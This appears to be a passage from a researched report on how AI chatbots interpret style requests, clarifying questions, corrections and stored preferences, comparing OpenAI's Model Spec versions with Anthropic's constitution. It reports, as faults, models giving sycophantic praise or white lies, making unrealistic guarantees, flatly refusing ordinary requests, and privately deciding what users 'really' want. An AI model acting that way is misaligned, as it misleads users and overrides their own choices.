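An assistant that calculated the value of each question did better than a model trained to ask questions. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, while the trained model satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Dong and colleagues likewise report that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions.

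Training can also improve the questions a model asks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. They then had the small model Qwen3-8B question a simulated user who knew the full description, and rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered. With as many questions as there were missing details, training raised this share from 27.7 percent to 78.2 percent. Training made almost no difference when the model asked no questions, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

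When the trained models could choose how many questions to ask, they tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

In the human part of the study, 76 people tried to reproduce photographs by writing a prompt and answering questions for as long as they liked. The trained model led to images closer to the originals, with an average of 2.81 answers per image instead of 4.90. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but each round took less time on average, 440 seconds instead of 534. These users had an exact target in front of them, but people who want a warmer email often don't, so good questions may achieve less for them.

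### What questions do to the user

People may check a text less carefully after answering questions about it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions before responding. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time reading the response (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted it unchanged more often (60 percent of the time, compared with 46).

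Some responses broke a requirement in the task, for example by scheduling the lock's installation in two weeks when it had to happen within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52 percent of these faulty responses, and the others accepted 39 percent. The acceptance rate was 60 percent when the error was in a part of the plan that a question had covered, and 43 percent when it was elsewhere.

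Part of this has a harmless explanation. The assistant matched the parts it had asked about to the user's preferences and filled in the rest at random, so the parts it had asked about did suit people better. People also accepted correct responses more often after questions (76 percent versus 61 percent).

Still, asking a question may draw the user's attention away from the rest of the email. If the chatbot asks a tenant whether to write "Sam" or "Mr. Reyes" and gets the greeting right, the tenant may be less likely to notice that the email no longer asks for someone to come this week.

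### Corrections as evidence

A correction rules out some levels and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Suppose the model's first draft is two steps more formal than the original email. If the tenant replies "less formal", the only level left is one step. If the reply is "more formal", three and four steps are left. Their probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so they are now two-thirds and one-third. The next draft should then be three steps more formal than the original, if too formal and not formal enough are equally bad.

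A model that uses only the latest correction can alternate forever between two wrong levels. Suppose the tenant wants the text three steps more formal, but the model always moves by two. The tenant asks for "more formal" after seeing the draft at two steps and "less formal" after the one at four, so the model returns to two. If it treated each correction as a limit, the second would narrow the range to between two and four.

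Corrections aren't perfectly reliable, so the model should keep some doubt about what the user wants. If a tenth of the users who want two or more steps reply "less formal" anyway, perhaps because the draft seems cold, the probability that the user wants one step is 0.87 instead of 1. Users may also change their minds once they see a draft, so a later correction should usually override an earlier one that it contradicts.

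Edits are more precise than words such as "less". If a user changes "Dear Mr. Reyes" to "Hi Sam" and leaves everything else alone, the greeting was probably the problem. Accepting a draft without comment is weaker evidence, since the user may be satisfied or just in a hurry.

### When repeated feedback overshoots

Some models handle even very clear corrections badly. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) asked three small open models for stories with a target formality between 0 and 1, and measured the result with a separate scoring model. If a story missed the target, the next message said whether it was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured scores. Each conversation lasted five turns.

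A model that has produced 0.8 when the user wanted 0.5 should be able to work out that moving to 0.2 would be too large a change. Yet the stories often overshot the target. Without examples in the first request, none of the models could cover the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B couldn't.

A model that can reach every level may still miss the one requested. Qwen3-4B came closest by the fifth turn, with a typical error of 0.09 when it had examples. In a separate test without examples, the larger Qwen 14B missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

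Poor use of feedback doesn't explain all the errors, because a model can't know in advance what a score of 0.3 means to an unfamiliar scoring program. The examples presumably helped by showing this. All the models were also far smaller than leading chatbots. But the overshooting shows that a developer can't assume repeated corrections, even numerical ones, will settle on the right level.

### Learning one person's scale

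Corrections can also teach a model what a particular user means by a word. *I Know What You're Probably Going to Say* (Schuster and Degen, 2020) found that when a speaker uses words such as "might" and "probably" in an unusually cautious or confident way, human listeners adjust how they interpret that speaker's later statements.

A model can do the same with "much more formal". Suppose half of users mean three steps by it, and the other half exaggerate and mean two. The model gives a new user three steps, and the user replies "too formal". If exaggerators say this 80 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, the probability that this user exaggerates rises from 50 to 80 percent. A second such correction, on another text, raises it to 94 percent. The next time this user types "much", the model should add two steps.

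A word's meaning also depends on the situation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people took the same uncertainty word to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. Similarly, a user's "much" may mean two steps in emails but three in speeches.

Current memory systems aren't good at this kind of learning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested it with four simulated users based on television characters. Each had preferences about things like tone, length and how often the assistant should ask for confirmation. Some preferences differed between work and personal life, and a few changed over time. Over 99 sessions, the users revealed their preferences only by reacting to what the assistant did.

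An assistant with no memory chose the right setting 49.6 percent of the time, averaged over four language models, barely better than chance at 45.2 percent. Three systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages did no better. They usually found what the user had talked about, but only 7 of the 334 searches that the researchers examined found a relevant preference. For example, a search prompted by an email about heating might find earlier emails about heating but miss the user's complaint that a letter to the bank was too stiff. A simpler system, which kept a summary that the assistant read in full, reached 59.2 percent.

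Even when told the right setting, the assistant had trouble following five of the 30, including "Terse". When it chose one of these five correctly, its behaviour matched the setting well only 60 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the other 25.

### How long a correction should last

When the tenant says "less formal", the correction certainly applies to this draft and probably to the next email to Sam, since the relationship is the same. It may or may not apply to a letter to the bank.

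Repetition is the best evidence that a correction reflects a general taste. Suppose 30 percent of users like informal writing everywhere and would correct 90 percent of a model's drafts for being too formal, and the rest would correct 30 percent of drafts for this reason. If a user makes this correction on a draft to one recipient, the probability that they have the general taste is 56 percent. It rises to 79 percent if they make the same correction on a draft to a second recipient, and to 92 percent with a third. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a reason to apply a correction narrowly at first and more widely as it recurs. The model could also ask, "Should I write all your emails this way?" This is one of the more valuable questions about style because the answer applies to so many texts.

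Li and colleagues' best system, which relied on a summary of the user's preferences, applied a preference from one context in the other in 26.9 percent of cases where the user wanted different things at work and in personal life. One user asked it in a personal conversation to handle one task at a time. It recorded this as a general rule and then followed it at work, where the user wanted related tasks organised together. Recording where and when the user made each correction would help prevent this.

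### When the situation should soften a setting

A standing preference can be clear but wrong for the occasion. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models stored preferences for things like a humorous tone or emojis, then had them write formal messages to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. One model began a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" GPT-5.2 applied 41 percent of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86 percent.

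Telling the models to use only suitable preferences reduced these rates to 22 percent for GPT-5.2 and 13 percent for Gemini. Both models still applied at least 85 percent of the preferences that suited the message. Newer models may do better without the instruction, but it was a simple fix. In the two model families tested, turning on reasoning made the models apply both suitable and unsuitable preferences more often.

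Other tests cover less formal situations. *PairPref* (2026) includes a user who likes challenging routes but is planning an outing with children. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) checks whether a model brings up a preference so often that it becomes tiresome.

A model can take a middle course between obeying a preference and dropping it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring the preference, letting it support the task, and letting it dominate.

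Suppose a user has set enthusiasm to More and writes that their father died this morning. They almost certainly chose the setting with ordinary conversations in mind, so it is weak evidence of what they want now. An excited reply would also do far more harm than a subdued one. But OpenAI's description of More includes interest as well as excitement, so the setting can still inform the reply, perhaps through a gentle question about the father.

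*SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' guidelines, includes sample replies to someone still grieving a year after their father's death. The good reply offers sympathy and says that grief often lingers, while the bad one tells the user to keep dwelling on it or move on. The example doesn't involve a style setting, but sympathy like this would suit a bereaved user whether they had chosen More or Less. Good news can override a setting too, since a user who has chosen Less but announces in capital letters that they got into law school probably wants congratulations.

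The model then has to decide when to return to the usual style. If the bereaved user's next message asks about trains to the funeral, an enthusiastic answer would still be jarring, even though the question is ordinary. Enthusiasm would be fine again in reply to a recipe request the following week. Returning a little late does less harm than returning too early. The setting should stay at More throughout because the user hasn't changed it.

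## What developers' published rules tell models to do

A developer's written rules partly determine how a model handles a setting that no longer suits the occasion. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the version of 29 October 2026 is the eighth since May 2024. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. The rules in both documents mostly cover whether a model may change its style, not by how much.

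Suppose a user pastes in an essay whose second half doesn't support its thesis, and types "be brutally honest about my essay". The model could reply in any of these ways:

- Gentle: "You've chosen a good topic, and the second half would be stronger if it supported your thesis."
- Plain: "The second half doesn't support your thesis."
- Savage: "The second half doesn't support your thesis, and it is painful to read."

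All three versions describe the same flaw. By "brutally", the user may only mean "very" and want complete candour without cruelty, or they may want the savage version.

### How literally to take the request

In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction a level of authority. Users cannot override the highest rules but can override many defaults. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, while either an explicit instruction or context, such as the user's history, can override a guideline. OpenAI's example is a request to speak like a realistic pirate, which overrides the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentioned swearing.

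The essay request is an easier case because the user has said what they want. OpenAI's default style at the time was warm, empathetic and helpful, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. An explicit request overrides a default at either of these levels, so the model can drop the compliment. But OpenAI permits such changes without specifying their extent. It allows the pirate to swear, for example, but doesn't indicate whether that means once a page or in every line. The model can at least use real pirates as a standard for "realistic", whereas "brutally" doesn't refer to any particular reviewer.

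In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to assume that users generally want what an average, reasonable person would want. For example, most people who ask for brutal honesty about an essay presumably want a plain assessment or a slightly harsher one. The rule gives the model a sensible first guess about what a user wants, but no information about how much users differ.

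OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the October 2026 version. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the model should grasp what people want and not just follow their instructions word for word. This could easily become an excuse for second-guessing them, and OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out something the user might regret, such as sending an angry email, but it may not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. A model that suspects the essay writer secretly wants encouragement therefore shouldn't quietly switch to the gentle version.

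Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If Claude read the essay request too literally, it might write insults because the user typed "brutally". If it read the request too liberally, it might rewrite the whole essay or judge whether the user should be writing at all. The constitution also lists blunt feedback and crude language among the behaviours that people can switch on. This is closer to the essay request than the pirate example is, but switching bluntness on doesn't settle how blunt Claude should be.

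### When to infer and when to ask

In October 2025, OpenAI told the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The value of a question, discussed in the previous section, rests on the same comparison. The model should usually attempt the task and say what information would improve the result. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to cover another Rochester.

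In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband. The model should first ask whether the card should be romantic, funny or both, and whether to include any memories. OpenAI treats an immediate, generic card as a violation. This exception to showing a draft first makes sense because the model can't guess a couple's memories, and a draft without them gives the user little to correct. The essay writer has already supplied the essay, so the model can review it at once and add, "I've left out the compliments. Tell me if you want this harsher or softer."

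Another example concerns a poem in which every line must have exactly 9 or 13 syllables. If the model isn't sure it has managed this, it should deliver the poem and suggest that the user check. The user can do that by counting syllables, whereas the only way to check the brutality of a review is whether it feels right to the person who asked for it.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a section on using context, such as memories and earlier conversations. The model should carry forward preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat themselves. But KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German summary, notes that a request made in one situation doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. For example, a user who asked for brutal honesty about an essay hasn't asked for it about next week's wedding speech.

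The model must also separate what a user said from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. For example, if the model has inferred from past chats that a user takes criticism badly, it must still follow the user's typed request.

An earlier explicit request is harder to set aside. 日本時事新聞 describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks for a lava cake. The model commits a violation if it orders the cake straight away, which ignores the earlier request, or flatly refuses, which gives that request too much weight. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait. Similarly, if the essay writer had once typed "don't let me ask for harsh feedback the night before a deadline", and the deadline is tomorrow, it would be worth asking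 once whether they want to make an exception.

According to KIberblick, OpenAI wants the model to answer fully and accurately when users ask how it used context. A user who has set warmth to More and gets a mild review could therefore ask whether the setting softened it.

### What a style request can't change

A request for brutal honesty should change a review's content less than the user might expect, because the user was entitled to an honest review anyway. OpenAI's October 2025 rules prohibit sycophancy and white lies. Under these rules, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and a user who wants a critique should get "a firm sounding board" instead of praise.

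OpenAI illustrates this with a user who simply asks what the model thinks of a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The acceptable reply is mostly complimentary, but it notes that the poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern and adds that this is fine. A reply that only admires the poem is a violation. If a request for "brutally honest" feedback had produced a longer list of serious faults, either the ordinary reply would have hidden some or the harsh one would have invented some.

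Inventing faults can be a way of pleasing the user, so a brutally honest review of a good essay is still favourable. In another example, a user shares a definition of the electoral college and calls it "kind of bad". OpenAI marks an entirely admiring reply as sycophantic, but also rejects one that vaguely agrees the definition is lacking.

The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, so a user can explicitly override it. But in October 2025 OpenAI promised that customization and personalization in its own products would never override any rule above a guideline. A warmth setting presumably counts as customization. If so, choosing More shouldn't make the model flatter the user, but typing "only tell me what you like about it" can still get the user a list of compliments. Giving the typed sentence more weight is reasonable because a click on More reveals little about what the user wants.

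The October 2026 version keeps a similar limit. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the model should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. The essay writer could get a one-sided review by asking for the strongest possible case against the essay, but asking for "brutally honest" feedback isn't an explicit request for one.

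Other limits protect the user's privacy and other people's safety. OpenAI's new section on context gives the example of a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant and now wants a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy, and a request to make it "more personal" presumably wouldn't change that. The highest rules apply in any style, so a model playing a pirate who is allowed to swear still can't explain how to build a biological weapon.

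Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin notes. THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and tells models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These priorities are about control over the model and don't help it choose between a plain review and a savage one.

### What OpenAI removed in October 2026

OpenAI replaced the Model Spec's main headings with five values. Faithfulness to what people intend comes first, and the others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. These changes matter most for style requests:

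| Subject | Version of August 2026 | Version of 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | A chapter called "Use appropriate style" | No chapter; most detailed guidance retired |
| Warmth, curiosity, love of humanity | Named as qualities the model should have | Dropped as separate instructions |
| Format | Use Markdown; keep voice replies short and conversational | Left mainly to users' preferences |
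| Levels of authority | Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline | The same five |
| Memory and context | No separate part | A part of its own |
| Social and professional norms | No separate principle | A new default to follow them |

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says in the new version that it deliberately leaves many details of style and personality open for users' preferences to fill in. This helps with the essay writer, who has expressed a preference, but less with a user who says nothing about style, because the model still has to choose one.

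OpenAI still chooses the default style, but less publicly. On the day it retired the guidance, it also made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it had rewritten a system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default, then made the same model's tone "more measured and grounded" in February. A user who sets warmth to More is asking for more warmth than the default at the time. With fewer written standards for the default, outsiders have less to compare such changes with.

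Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's description of the cuts as style guidance. He argues that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and that OpenAI should have given it more authority instead of retiring it. If kindness is a style, a request to be "brutally honest" turns it off, but if it is a value, the model should still try to help the writer and focus on explaining how to repair the essay's second half.

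### What the documents leave open about the essay

| Document | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, February 2025 | The user's request overrides the warm default | How much of the warmth to remove |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | Report real flaws, invent none, and start without a trivial question | Whether an average person means the plain or the savage version |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | Don't soften the review on a guess about what the user "really" wants | How harsh the user does want it |
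| Claude's constitution | Users can switch on blunt feedback | How blunt it should be once it is on |

The gentle version is a poor answer under all four because it presents a serious flaw as a suggestion after the user has asked for the opposite. Choosing between the plain and savage versions requires considering how likely the user is to want each one and how bad a wrong guess would be, as earlier sections described.

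### Detailed rules or judgement

Detailed rules make a model predictable. In both 2025 versions, OpenAI gives the example of a request for code, where the model could explain its work or just supply code that runs. The model could in theory work out the right choice from general principles each time, but users would find it harder to know what to expect. With a written default, users know which response to expect, and anyone who dislikes the default can change it.

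Outsiders can also test a model against a written rule. *SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about behaviour and found consistency gaps of up to 20 percent. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke a rule to be "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, including its rules on personality and style. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it would be hard to measure how far they fall short without specific rules.

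Rules also limit how much a developer imposes its own values on users. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained a model to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, the company would be adjudicating morality on a very broad level. On a smaller scale, a model that decides for itself how much criticism is good for people would apply its developer's taste to everyone's essays.

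But detailed rules go out of date, and they fail in unforeseen cases. In August 2026, OpenAI had to remove guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code lasted only four days. If only one paragraph of a draft works, a rule for brutal honesty such as "give no compliments" would stop the model from saying so, though the writer needs to know that before cutting anything.

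The best argument for judgement is that the right amount depends on too many things for a list of rules to cover every combination. A novelist with a year to revise, a student with a deadline tomorrow and a fourteen-year-old sharing a first story could all type the same request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well where their instructions run out. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the new Model Spec is a set of rules for action while Claude's constitution stresses character and virtue, and that the gap between the two has widened.

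Judgement is harder to audit. If Claude gives the student a mild review, an outsider can't easily tell whether it weighed the deadline or just failed to be blunt.

Worked examples could help, because they teach judgement and give testers something to check. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The lava cake example seems to have this problem, because its two wrong answers are to ignore the earlier request and to refuse outright, so asking is the obvious choice. A harder example would have the essay writer add "I'm quite nervous about this one" after asking for brutal honesty. OpenAI could then rank gentle, plain and savage responses and explain the ranking.

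Rules are better suited to setting limits on a style request than to specifying how strongly to apply it, because a tester can check a limit with a yes or no. For example, a tester could request an "honest", a "blunt" and a "brutally honest" review of the same essay. All three reviews should identify the same serious flaws, and the tone should get harsher in that order. To find out whether the "brutally honest" review is too harsh or not harsh enough, a developer would have to ask many people who make that request.
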